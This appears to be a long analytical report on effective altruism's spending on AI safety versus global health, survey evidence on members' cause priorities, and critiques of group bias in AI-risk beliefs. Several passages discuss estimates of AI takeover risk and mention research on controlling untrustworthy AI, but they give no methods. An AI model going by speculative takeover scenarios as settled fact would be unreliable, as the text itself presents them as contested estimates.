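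Davis took his figures from the *EA Grants Database*, a website that collects only the grants large funders publish. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, so Davis's total is missing at least $160 million. Most of that seems to be health money. Davis's $490 million for catastrophic risks is close to Moore's half of $1 billion, but Moore's 35 per cent for global health comes to $350 million, more than twice Davis's figure. The database may also file some health grants under other headings. Davis is right that Coefficient gives more to catastrophic risks than to health, but the ratio is probably about 1.4 to 1, not the 3 to 1 his figures imply.

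Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) gives a total of over $400 million for "global health and wellbeing". This includes campaigns for better treatment of farm chickens and for denser housing in California, so the category is too broad to settle the matter.

The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the smaller funders of AI safety. Most of its grants go to reducing existential risk from AI, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, but Moore puts its total for 2025 at only about $30 million. Among funders other than Coefficient and GiveWell, the share of giving that went to catastrophic risks fell from 30 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2025. Their total giving rose, so the amount stayed at around $100 million. Nearly all the growth in money for catastrophic risks therefore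 came from Coefficient.

### The figures for 2026

Both big organisations have announced much larger sums for 2026. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it is on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). GiveWell approved $418 million in grants in 2025 (GiveWell, 2026). By July, it expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

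According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), Coefficient Giving had contributed $100 million a year to GiveWell's recommendations since 2023. It had promised $175 million for 2026, then raised that to $1 billion in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

| Source and what it counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
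| Coefficient Giving: biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell: grants, all for global health and development | under $350 million | $418 million | about $1 billion expected |
| Coefficient Giving: money promised for GiveWell's grants | $100 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Moore: whole movement, catastrophic risks | about $240 million | about $600 million | no estimate yet |
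| Moore: whole movement, global health | no estimate | about $1 billion | no estimate yet |
| Jacobin: Coefficient's published grants, long-term risk | – | nearly $490 million | – |
| Jacobin: Coefficient's published grants, global health | – | about $150 million | – |

The rows overlap, so adding them up counts some money twice. Coefficient's promise of $1 billion and GiveWell's expected $1 billion in grants total less than $2 billion for global health, because GiveWell will pay for many of its grants with Coefficient's money. In 2025 GiveWell used $128 million from Coefficient for grants. Moore avoids double counting by leaving Coefficient's money out of GiveWell's $490 million.

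GiveWell's total for a year also depends on what is counted. In 2025 it raised $616 million, directed $427 million and approved $418 million in grants. The difference between the last two is money that donors gave to particular charities on its advice. GiveWell raised much more than it granted because it tries to start each year with enough to cover all of that year's grants, so most of what donors gave in 2025 was for later grants. Counting money when donors give it therefore shows global health growing sooner than counting it when charities get it.

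Commitments also differ from a year's spending. Coefficient's recent AI grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If Coefficient counts both in full in 2026, they add $138 million to the year's total, although the two organisations will together spend only about $58 million a year. GiveWell counts multi-year grants the same way, so this inflates both sides of the comparison.

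The AI row may be incomplete. Coefficient's AI and biosecurity figures for 2025 total $416 million, but half of its giving that year was about $500 million. AI policy isn't in the label and may account for much of the difference. Even if all of the $500 million except biosecurity went to AI, the movement spent at most about $535 million on AI in 2025, roughly half of what it spent on global health, so Robinson's statement holds for that year.

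### Why Coefficient is spending faster

In his March 2026 letter, Berger warned that Coefficient's giving to AI might not increase dramatically that year. In August, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The head of Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grantmaking gives two main reasons. First, many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and the head now expects it sooner because of rapid progress in AI, the rise of AI agents that write code and the leading companies' rapid revenue growth. Second, Coefficient expects a wave of new donors and wants to help organisations grow before the money arrives, because they need time to hire and plan. It has also cut steps from its approval process, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A $10 million grant to get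 top mathematicians working on AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation.

The first reason is the kind of belief critics have in mind, though Coefficient says most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer. The second would apply to any cause expected to attract rich new donors, and Coefficient also gives it as the main reason for the $1 billion for GiveWell. It thinks later donors will pay for many of the best health programmes, so its own money will save more lives if spent now.

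AI is a secondary reason for the health spending. Coefficient and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, expect that transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less aid. That would be a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. Belief in transformative AI is therefore helping to bring forward spending on vaccines and bednets, although critics usually assume it takes money away from the poor. The same belief would also justify spending less on vaccines and bednets later.

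Coefficient has lowered its standards for health grants so that it can spend so much more. It used to require a grant to save a year of healthy life for about $50, and now it accepts $100. GiveWell has also lowered its threshold, and estimates that this will allow about $90 million of extra grants in 2026.

Coefficient calls the extra health money "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state", but says it aims to keep increasing its AI grants as long as it finds good ones. Global health also has other donors, including individuals who gave GiveWell $516 million in 2025. If Coefficient's contribution returned to its old level, health spending would probably fall but stay above where it was in 2024.

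### Whether the movement funds itself

Davis argues that, judged by where its money goes, effective altruism has become a way to support "a self-selecting, insular subculture based around the tech industry". Coefficient and others fund many AI safety conferences, fellowships and think tanks, and the people who benefit most directly are other effective altruists.

Coefficient's own account partly supports him. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project in which students prepared software engineers for careers in AI safety. The programme, now called MATS, runs several groups a year of about 100 people each, and it reports that over 80 per cent of its former members work full time in AI safety and security. Some work for AI companies or governments, and others presumably for organisations that Coefficient also funds. Berger mentions in his letter that his wife joined the MATS staff in December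 2025.

But a charity for cancer research mostly pays cancer researchers, and that doesn't mean it exists for their benefit. Davis's figures show who earns the money, but it is harder to tell whether their work benefits anyone else. An outsider can check this for bednets but hardly for AI safety, and the figures would look the same whether the field was doing vital work or only providing good jobs for its members.

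They also can't show that the movement is only funding itself. Coefficient Giving's biggest grant ever, as of this autumn, is the $276 million it gave jointly with GiveWell to the Against Malaria Foundation for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its biggest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies will normally go straight to the Against Malaria Foundation.

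Davis also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own test of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He considers the problem intractable because nobody has a robust technical plan for making AI safe, and he thinks Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation shows that it is not neglected. Neither argument works as it stands. Tractability measures how much useful progress more money would bring, and a field can make such progress without a complete plan. The valuation reflects what investors paid for a share of Anthropic's future profits, so it is weak evidence of how much money safety research has.

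Coefficient's own figures make the point about neglectedness much stronger. An extra $1 million would have raised its AI safety spending by 0.6 per cent in 2024 but raises it by only 0.1 per cent in 2026. By the movement's equation, each extra dollar now does about a sixth as much good, unless the work has become more important or more tractable. Coefficient believes both have happened. It thinks AI is more urgent because it may arrive sooner, and Berger writes that researchers can learn more from experiments on today's capable models than they could from earlier ones. These changes may make up for the sixfold fall, but Coefficient hasn't published a calculation showing that they do.

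### The expected money from Anthropic

All of these sums are small compared with what Anthropic's founders and staff might give. The seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private share price in October. When the company went public a month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That is 56 times the amount the whole movement directed to its causes in 2025.

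Nobody can rely on getting this money, because Anthropic's filing for the offering describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable and doesn't specify when the founders will give or to whom. Many of the company's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. But they have a strong incentive to give, because Anthropic matches their gifts of shares. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that a programme for early employees matched donations at three to one, and that about half of the staff take part in donation matching.

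An estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the intended giving from the leading American AI companies at $37 billion or more a year. It assumes that the newly rich will give away about 10 per cent of their wealth annually. In earlier booms, the newly rich gave about 1 to 1.5 per cent, as a speaker points out in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. At that rate, the $37 billion would be $4 billion to $6 billion, which is still two or three times the movement's total giving for 2025.

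It is unclear how much of the money would go to AI safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took Giving What We Can's pledge as a student and wrote a guest post for GiveWell in 2010, but he now distances himself from effective altruism. In his January 2026 essay on AI's risks, which set out the founders' pledge, he argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. At least one founder plans to donate to a savings scheme for American children, according to the US Treasury secretary. Peter Singer sees "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty, and a charity that studies wild animal welfare also hopes for new donors.

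Anthropic has also promised 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offering price, to a separate Public Benefit Fund. The fund may help people whose jobs AI affects, perhaps by paying them directly. Anthropic says much of its safety research will continue inside the company, so the fund does not count as money for AI safety.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains that its future funding for health is uncertain because it depends on the value of some very volatile assets, the share that donors soon give away and the share of those gifts that goes to health. These factors multiply, so if each were half what Coefficient expects, only an eighth of the money would arrive. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson said they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally,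 but they haven't disclosed which one, so outsiders can't tell which causes it will support.

### Level and trend

Global health will probably still receive more than AI in 2026, but no longer much more. GiveWell expects to grant about $1 billion. If Coefficient's other health grants and those of smaller funders stay at their 2025 levels, they will add over $400 million, bringing the total to about $1.4 billion. On the same assumption, AI will receive about $1.1 billion, nearly all of it from Coefficient.

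Coefficient's commitments to AI safety have grown about sixfold in two years, while GiveWell's grants have roughly tripled. Much of GiveWell's growth depends on money that Coefficient doesn't plan to give again. Coefficient originally promised GiveWell $175 million for 2026, which it expected to be a little over 10 per cent of its giving that year (GiveWell 2025). GiveWell was then aiming to grant $500 million or more. If both had kept to those plans while AI grants grew as they did, AI might well have overtaken global health in 2026.

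## What effective altruists believe and work on

A few rich donors decide where most of the movement's money goes, so grants are weak evidence of what ordinary members think. The best evidence is the EA Survey, which has run since 2014. In the 2024 survey, AI and global health tied as the top causes, but the most involved members favoured AI, and the movement's leaders favoured it more strongly.

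### The 2024 survey

About 1,850 people rated each cause on a five-point scale that ran from no resources at all to top priority. Pedersen and Moss, who analysed the answers, found this pattern:

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
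| Climate change | – | 35% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

People rated every cause separately, so one person could put both AI and global health at the top. In 2015 global health had a clear lead. AI has risen steadily since then, and between 2022 and 2024 only AI and animal welfare gained support. Climate change lost the most support among members who once took it seriously. It was among the five highest-rated causes in 2019, according to *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*. By 2024, more respondents wanted to give it little or nothing than considered it a near-top priority.

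The survey also asked people to divide the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* gives the average answers as 36.6 per cent for helping people in the near term, 35.0 per cent for longtermist causes, 24.3 per cent for helping animals in the near term and 10.0 per cent for everything else. These add up to 105.9 per cent because Pedersen and Moss averaged each category over only the people who filled it in. Someone who left "other" blank probably meant zero, but the blank didn't lower the average. If that explains the whole excess, the true figure for "other" is about 4 per cent and the rest are right.

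In 2025, 10 per cent of the movement's money went to animals, 50 per cent to global health and 30 per cent to catastrophic risks. Members wanted animals to get more than twice their share, global health to get less, and longtermist causes to get slightly more than catastrophic risks did. So spending that year was no more tilted towards such risks than members wanted, though the jump in AI grants during 2026 may have changed that.

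None of these questions mentions superintelligence or a singularity. A respondent who worries about AI-designed viruses and one who expects a machine to take over the world would both choose "AI risks". In 2022, 46 per cent of respondents agreed that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, a view close to strong longtermism, and 37 per cent disagreed. Agreement was slightly lower in 2024. If about 70 per cent rate AI as a top or near-top priority and fewer than half endorse strong longtermism, at least roughly a quarter must rate AI highly without endorsing strong longtermism.

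One forum user similarly said that most people who worry about AI expect trouble within ten years, and that their concern doesn't depend on future generations. Moss replied that respondents who rate AI highly give almost twice as large a share to the longtermist category as others do. But the survey labelled that category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone worried only about people alive today would probably have chosen it too. Moss's better evidence is that people who agree with the statement about the long-term future are much more likely to rate AI highly. Many members evidently accept longtermism and prioritize AI, and a sizeable minority prioritize AI without accepting longtermism.

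### Who answers

Nobody has a list of effective altruists from which to draw a random sample. *2024 version of the EA survey*, the project's proposal, planned to reach people through online forums, social media, local groups and the movement's own organisations. Someone who read Singer years ago and has given to a malaria charity every month since may never hear of the survey. Such people probably favour global health, so the survey may overstate support for AI as a cause among everyone who acts on the movement's ideas. The organisers can check whether answers differ between these channels, but they can't learn from this how people outside all of them would answer.

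Surveys of effective altruists can rank causes in opposite orders depending on whom they sample. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a rival survey of people who spent more than five hours a week working on a particular cause. Its organisers concluded that active members were lukewarm about longtermism and found AI less promising than global health or animal welfare. Moss objected that highly engaged people in the EA Survey rate AI above global health. The organisers replied that nearly everyone in their sample was highly engaged, whereas the EA Survey included hundreds of people who were earning money to give away or hadn't yet chosen a cause. Both groups meant to describe the movement's most active members, but they probably reached different ones. A survey that recruits through more animal charities, for example, will find more support for animal welfare.

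About 40 per cent fewer people answered the survey in 2024 than in 2022, so a rise in AI's average rating could mean that people changed their minds or that different people responded.

### Towards the centre of the movement

How involved people are predicts their priorities better than age, sex or ethnicity. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation behind the EA Survey, also questioned 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting of the movement's leaders. Its results extend the pattern:

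| Share of resources each group would give | Longtermist | Near-term, people | Near-term, animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less engaged members | 29.7% | 45.8% | – |
| All respondents | 35.0% | 36.6% | 24.3% |
| Highly engaged members | 38.9% | 29.6% | 26.1% |
| Leaders | 45.2% | 22.6% | 23.8% |

The share of money for near-term human causes halves from the top row to the bottom row. The longtermist share rises by about half but is still a minority of the total.

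Leaders and members differ less over AI than critics might expect. Leaders would give it 26.8 per cent, while members would give it an average of 23.2 per cent, according to a smaller survey of about 600 members in the winter of 2023–24. They differ much more over global health, to which members would give 29.7 per cent and leaders 15.7 per cent. Part of that gap, but not most of it, arises because leaders chose from a longer list of options, including community building, to which they would give 10.2 per cent.

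Leaders have also moved towards global health. Those at the 2024 meeting gave it a share about 50 per cent larger than a similar group did in 2019. They also gave considerably more to farm animals, while AI's average share hardly changed. Individual answers for AI ranged from about 5 to 45 per cent. This is weak evidence of a trend, because only 25 people answered, they had half an hour to think, and the organisers had chosen that year's guests partly for their knowledge of branding and funding. The results don't support the idea that leaders are becoming steadily more absorbed in AI, though they predate the forecasts of 2025 and 2026.

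Dylan Matthews blamed the turn to AI on white men from the technology industry. The movement largely fits his description, since 69 per cent of survey respondents in 2024 were men and 75 per cent were white. But among people equally involved, men would give longtermist causes only slightly more than others would. If sex matters much, it is probably because it affects who becomes deeply involved.

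### Persuasion or departure

Either of two explanations would produce this table. Defenders say that people who spend longer with the arguments find them convincing, while critics suspect that people who aren't convinced leave.

Suppose 100 people join, of whom 60 favour global health and 40 favour AI. If 20 of the 60 change their minds, 60 per cent of the group now favours AI. If nobody changes their mind but 33 of the 60 leave, 40 of the remaining 67 favour AI, which is also about 60 per cent. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether people changed their minds or left.

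There is evidence for both persuasion and departures. In 2019, 42 per cent of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining, so persuasion of some kind was common. Of those who changed, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty and 54 per cent had moved to the long-term future. But disagreement about causes was also the second most common reason that people in 2019 gave for losing interest in the movement. *EA Survey 2018 Series How Long Do EAs Stay in EA* gives a rough guess of 60 per cent for the retention rate. If that is right, enough people leave for departures alone to produce the shift. The paper also guesses that most people leave for everyday reasons, such as finishing university, having children or moving to another town. Those departures change the balance of opinion only if they are more common among people who favour one cause.

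By 2018, the movement was also attracting people who already cared about AI. Even newcomers had leaned strongly towards near-term causes in 2015, but the newcomers of 2018 were far more favourable to longtermist ones. Existing members had not yet had time to persuade these people or drive any away, unless some left within months.

A simpler explanation for part of the gradient may be that members have different resources in mind, so they could answer differently even if they agreed about everything. Among highly engaged members, 42 per cent say their main way of doing good is to work full time on an important cause, and 17 per cent say it is giving money. Among less engaged members, the figures are 12 and 38 per cent. A donor with $500 can buy bednets and see roughly what they achieve, while a programmer choosing a career may have more to offer AI safety than malaria control.

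Following the same people over time would help to separate these explanations. The survey's organisers can link answers from different years through email addresses, as they have done to study political views. For causes, they would need to check whether people who answered in both 2022 and 2024 came to rate AI more highly, and whether those missing from the 2024 data had rated it lower in 2022. If the people who stayed barely changed and the missing people had mostly favoured global health, critics would be right about how the consensus formed. About three-quarters of the 2022 respondents couldn't be found in the 2024 data, so someone would also have to ask a sample of them whether they had left the movement or only skipped a survey.

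Even if most people had changed their minds, good arguments might not be the reason, because people also adopt the opinions of those they admire.

### 80,000 Hours and MacAskill's third way

Organisations have moved further towards AI than the average member has. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the career-advice group 80,000 Hours said it would put its active effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI, and keep its existing material online. It thought that AGI was plausible within a decade, that the risks were significant and that few people were working on them. In the EA Forum version, it called AGI plausible by 2030.

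The decision matters because 80,000 Hours is one of the main ways students and young professionals discover the movement. *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a post by a self-described young and new member, reports that roughly 80 per cent of new podcasts and other content would be about AGI. The writer thought the change might well be justified but disliked how little say the community had in it. Staff replied to such critics that the group had for years ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem. They accepted that a narrower focus might put off their traditional audience, but thought a broad one would misrepresent their views.

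That is a fair defence against the charge of dishonesty, but it is less reassuring to people who valued 80,000 Hours as a place to compare causes. A student deciding between malaria and AI can still read the old pages on malaria, but fewer people are now paid to update them or make the case for working on it. Arden Koehler, who has worked at 80,000 Hours, acknowledged "some concerning signs" of people losing sight of the larger goal while pursuing one means to it. Koehler had also met people in AI safety who questioned the field's prevailing views, and thought a central difficulty for the whole movement was staying open-minded while focusing enough to be useful.

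In his 2025 essay, MacAskill proposed that effective altruism help society as a whole prepare for AGI and take up problems that AI safety usually leaves out. These include what character AI systems should have, whether they can suffer or deserve rights, how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, and who should govern space. He offered this as an alternative to two attitudes he kept meeting. Some people, many of them in AI safety, regarded effective altruism as a legacy movement that could be left to fade, while others wanted it to return to global health, animals and giving.

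By his rough figures, 30 per cent or more of what the movement teaches would cover such newer causes, and perhaps half of its public online debate would concern the transition to AGI. About 15 per cent of members would work mainly on the newer causes at first, and 30 per cent or more would later. Work on global health, animal welfare, AI safety and pandemic protection would continue.

His main reason is neglectedness, the movement's usual test of a cause. AI safety now has fellowships that train newcomers, and some employers offer technical researchers around $1 million a year, including shares. But hardly anyone trains people to work on AI-assisted coups. Here the test favors work outside the part of AI that has attracted the most money.

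But the proposal also ties the movement more closely to a forecast. Bednets will be useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2080, while research on the legal rights of AI systems may be worth little if they remain tools for decades. MacAskill sees a reasonable chance that AI will not surpass people within ten years, even after enormous investment, and says timelines would then probably become much longer. He plans to keep his own focus for five years and then reassess. That is a more definite commitment than most people with strong views on AI have made, although five years is long enough for a movement to lose its experts in other fields.

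He also denies having left effective altruism for AI. He sees AI as a set of predictions that bear on nearly every cause, including how poor countries might share in the gains. A critic could reply that relating every subject to AI is a sign of fixation. Whether that is fair depends on how sound the predictions are, since an economist in 1942 could reasonably have considered the war when judging every policy.

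### Whether global health is a front

Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argued in 2023 that the movement had always talked to the public and new recruits about global poverty, while its core members talked to each other about AI and existential risk. The New Atlantis similarly distinguishes "Normie EA", the sensible side that the movement likes to show the public, from "Weird EA", with its group houses, rationality workshops and disillusioned former members.

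Gleiberman is right that leaders and highly engaged members care more about AI than newcomers do, and that this difference is old. People from Yudkowsky's institute attended the first summit in 2013. The way the movement introduces itself also fits her account. Levov mainly remembers the drowning child from Robinson's talk. At the EA Global conference in New York in October 2025, staff gave Levov a T-shirt with three statements that a visitor could accept without having heard of superintelligence: the world is awful, it is better than it once was, and it "can still be much better".

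Calling global health a front is a stronger claim, because it means that leaders use it to attract people they intend to direct elsewhere. Global health received the largest share of the money in 2025, which counts against this claim, since few organisations spend more on a front than on their real purpose. Effective altruists have also been open about their interest in AI recently. 80,000 Hours announced its decision publicly, and Robinson told the news agency AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis.

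The leaders' answers in 2024 also fit poorly with the claim. On average they leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than the movement's other ideas. They strongly agreed that AI safety should include many more people who aren't effective altruists, and that most outreach about AI should avoid the movement's ideas. Leaders who relied on bednets to attract recruits for AI would be unlikely to want AI safety kept so separate from the movement. The leaders may have wanted to keep an unpopular brand away from AI, but that would be a different kind of concealment from the one Gleiberman describes.

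If people join the movement because of poverty and those who stay longest end up working on AI, the effect on newcomers is much the same as if someone had planned it. When 80,000 Hours changed its focus, one forum user raised this worry, asking what would happen to people who come in through intuitive causes such as global health. In the winter survey of 2023–24, 57 per cent of members thought they would probably have joined even if the movement had done little on the causes they then cared about, and about 32 per cent thought they probably wouldn't have. The second group has the best grounds for feeling misled if its cause later lost priority.

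By 2026 effective altruism's public image had shifted toward AI. The New Atlantis begins its account with Silicon Valley scandals and Yudkowsky's call for limits on AI, because the public had heard about them. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) profiles the revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, where students discuss their careers, and presents them as young people determined to save humanity from AI. Olvera, who defends the movement, complains that it paid for bednets but is now known for saying that AI will kill everyone. Critics had earlier made the reverse complaint, that the malaria work obscured the AI work.

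### How likely members think catastrophe is

People who think AI will almost certainly turn out well can give AI safety as high a priority as people who expect disaster. Even if the risk of disaster is only 1 per cent, money spent on AI safety can do as much good as money given to malaria charities, provided that it removes enough of that risk.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are at one extreme. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for the century is far lower. MacAskill, who found the book's arguments disappointing, says many people he talks to put the risk of an AI takeover much higher than he does.

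These differences affect what people work on. If the chance of a takeover is 95 per cent, plans for a good society after AGI matter in only 5 per cent of cases, and nearly all effort should go into preventing the takeover. If it is 10 per cent, people keep control in 90 per cent of cases, and it matters a great deal who holds power and how people treat AI systems that might be conscious. MacAskill admits that his main arguments look weak to anyone nearly certain of doom. Some people with much higher estimates than his still agree that the newer causes matter.

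Olvera says the extreme view is unusual in AI safety. When asked about "doom", people in the field tend to name specific worries, such as attacks on power grids, new biological weapons or damage to democracy. Many would rather not be called "AI safety" people. Many newcomers join because they care about AI and have no interest in effective altruism, so Olvera thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement. MacAskill has seen the same thing at universities, where AI safety groups often displace effective altruism groups. If they are right, effective altruists may become less occupied with AI because the people most occupied with it no longer join effective altruism.

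Olvera makes a more damaging claim about the pessimists. Some really do put the odds of extinction at 50 per cent or more, but after many conversations Olvera believes that more of them think the odds are lower and express certainty to make others act. If so, they are exaggerating, which is a different fault from fanaticism and arguably a worse one in a movement that prizes honest probabilities. Their public statements would also be poor evidence of what members believe. Olvera's impression comes from personal acquaintance, and people may soften their views when talking to a sceptical friend. The EA Survey could test this impression by asking respondents for their odds anonymously and comparing the answers with the pessimists' public statements.

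## How a shared focus could bias judgement

Effective altruists who give AI top priority may have weighed the arguments well, or they may belong to a group in which those arguments would look strong even if they were weak. Several insiders have described how such a group could form a mistaken view. Their accounts can't show how large the error is, or even that there is one, because groups can also underrate a danger. To find out, people have to compare what the group and its critics predicted with what happened.

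### Who stays to argue

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, was once involved in a rationality camp for young people. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) puts the chance of doom from AI at around 10 per cent. But he thinks something has gone wrong when people treat doom as almost certain. He writes that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community has put the same effort into looking for arguments against that view.

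Suppose that 1,000 bright people hear the case for AI risk and 100 find it convincing. Some of the 100 make a career of it, and the other 900 go back to what they were doing. Ten years later, a newcomer finds many detailed arguments for the case and only a few dismissive remarks against it, and would find the same even if the 900 had been right. One of Sempere's teammates compares this with Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents, but adds that biologists once built up a similar body of answers to creationists, and the biologists were right. The imbalance is therefore not evidence against the belief, but it makes winning most of the debates only weak evidence for it.

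Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had raised the problem at the movement's conference in London. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) said that the published case for a catastrophic accident with superintelligence was mostly one book by Bostrom and some essays by Yudkowsky. Most of it predated the recent rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Many AI researchers found the argument implausible, but hardly any had written out where it went wrong. Someone who took the risk seriously agreed in a reply, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, writing, "We have no good critics." When 80,000 Hours (2020) interviewed Garfinkel two years later, it acknowledged that the arguments for this risk had already moved millions of dollars and many careers.

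Criticism of the case for worrying about the singularity has improved. Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor have all argued against parts of that case in detail, though far more people still earn a living from work that accepts it.

Sempere has also noticed that moving to the San Francisco Bay Area often raises a person's estimate of AI risk, and he doubts that the Bay Area has better evidence. The Center for Applied Rationality ran workshops on clear thinking, and he quotes a co-founder who said after leaving that one hidden aim had been "luring people into being scared about AI risk". Taking people away from their normal lives makes them more open to strange ideas, true or false. Sempere's own bad experience was mostly at the camp the center organised until 2019, and he doesn't necessarily expect it to generalise.

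### One opinion counted many times

Agreement about AI risk can look stronger than it is when people share a source. If ten colleagues each put the risk at 10 per cent, but eight of them took the number from Toby Ord's book, the group has only three separate estimates, and nobody can tell this by asking for the number alone. Garfinkel raised a similar concern in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, where he argued that people were giving Yudkowsky's views on AI risk more weight than his past forecasts justified.

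A forecasting tournament in 2022 gave some evidence that earlier estimates influence later ones. Participants' background notes on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5 per cent. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 3 per cent. The similarity could be a coincidence, and anchoring on earlier figures can lower estimates as well as raise them. One participant, who put the risk at 22 per cent, suspected that others had treated Ord's 10 per cent as the highest estimate a sensible person could give and had stayed below it.

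The wording of a question greatly affects the answers of people who haven't thought about the subject. In a related survey, members of the public put the chance of extinction at about 5 per cent when asked for a percentage. Their median answer was 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds and given examples of very unlikely events. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a confession by a former believer, suggests one reason. People write the number of possible future lives as a power of ten, which is easy to increase, but they write probabilities as percentages, and a tiny percentage looks absurd because it has so many zeros.

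The wording probably affected experts less, because they had mostly formed a view before anyone asked them, but nobody has run the same test on them.

### Criticism and the people who pay for it

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that their field's methods weren't yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They mainly criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the oldest and most influential in the field. They objected, as Grba later did, that its definition of catastrophe assumes a technologically advanced future is a good one. They also complained that the field dismissed the option of not building a dangerous technology. That complaint looks stronger now that Yudkowsky himself wants to stop AI research.

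Cremer's forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, describes what happened before the paper was published. More than 20 people reviewed it, and the published version was the 28th. Senior scholars privately warned Cremer and Kemp that criticising the movement's central figures could cost them and their institutions grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Some of these scholars tried to prevent publication. Cremer and Kemp lost friends and collaborators over the paper. They said they didn't know whether the fear of losing grants was justified.

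The funders denied it in the replies. MacAskill apologised for what the two had gone through and offered to help pay for other in-depth criticism. One grantmaker wrote that the paper would not count against them in any of his decisions, and another commenter said that whoever had claimed otherwise did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

These assurances were probably sincere, but they came too late to prevent the harm. A scholar who expects to lose a grant keeps quiet whether or not the funder would have withdrawn it, and the funder never learns what the scholar would have written. In a field with many funders, the scholar could apply elsewhere. Several people thanked Cremer and Kemp privately and asked not to be named.

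Some of the hostility may have been ordinary peer review, though. One reader thought the paper was poorly argued because it took on too much at once, and said it ignored the standard replies. Cremer and Kemp reply that the best predictor of a reviewer's hostility was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. This is weak evidence because they are reporting on their own reviewers, but it is what they would see if the field were biased. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer wrote that disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting", a problem that a funder's promise not to retaliate does not address.

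### Boldness, drift and weak feedback

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel listed some social reasons why effective altruists might take too much interest in AI. It is more fun to discuss than most causes, it is a surprising answer to what matters most, and by then it had become part of the community's culture. *Three biases* adds a more personal motive, which is that working to save the world would give the writer's life objective significance. Sempere thinks Bay Area leaders treat arguments for higher risk as the rational ones, which rewards people for finding more of them. At a social event he met someone who put the chance of doom by 2070 at 96 per cent. That person had done badly on a calibration test, which measures how well people's stated confidence matches how often they are right.

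That example involves only one person at one party, and members can also win respect by criticising the movement. For example, Garfinkel's post about Yudkowsky has 291 points on the EA Forum, where readers vote on what they think is worth reading.

Social pressure does more damage when nothing outside the group corrects it, and people who work on AI safety get little feedback. Garfinkel therefore suggested watching for what he called justification drift. If a community's interest in AI stays the same while its reasons keep changing, those reasons may not be the cause of that interest. He said he had seen this in himself, as his main worry had shifted from accidents with superintelligence to AI making wars more likely. He also knew technical researchers who had dropped the intelligence explosion from their argument but were still just as concerned.

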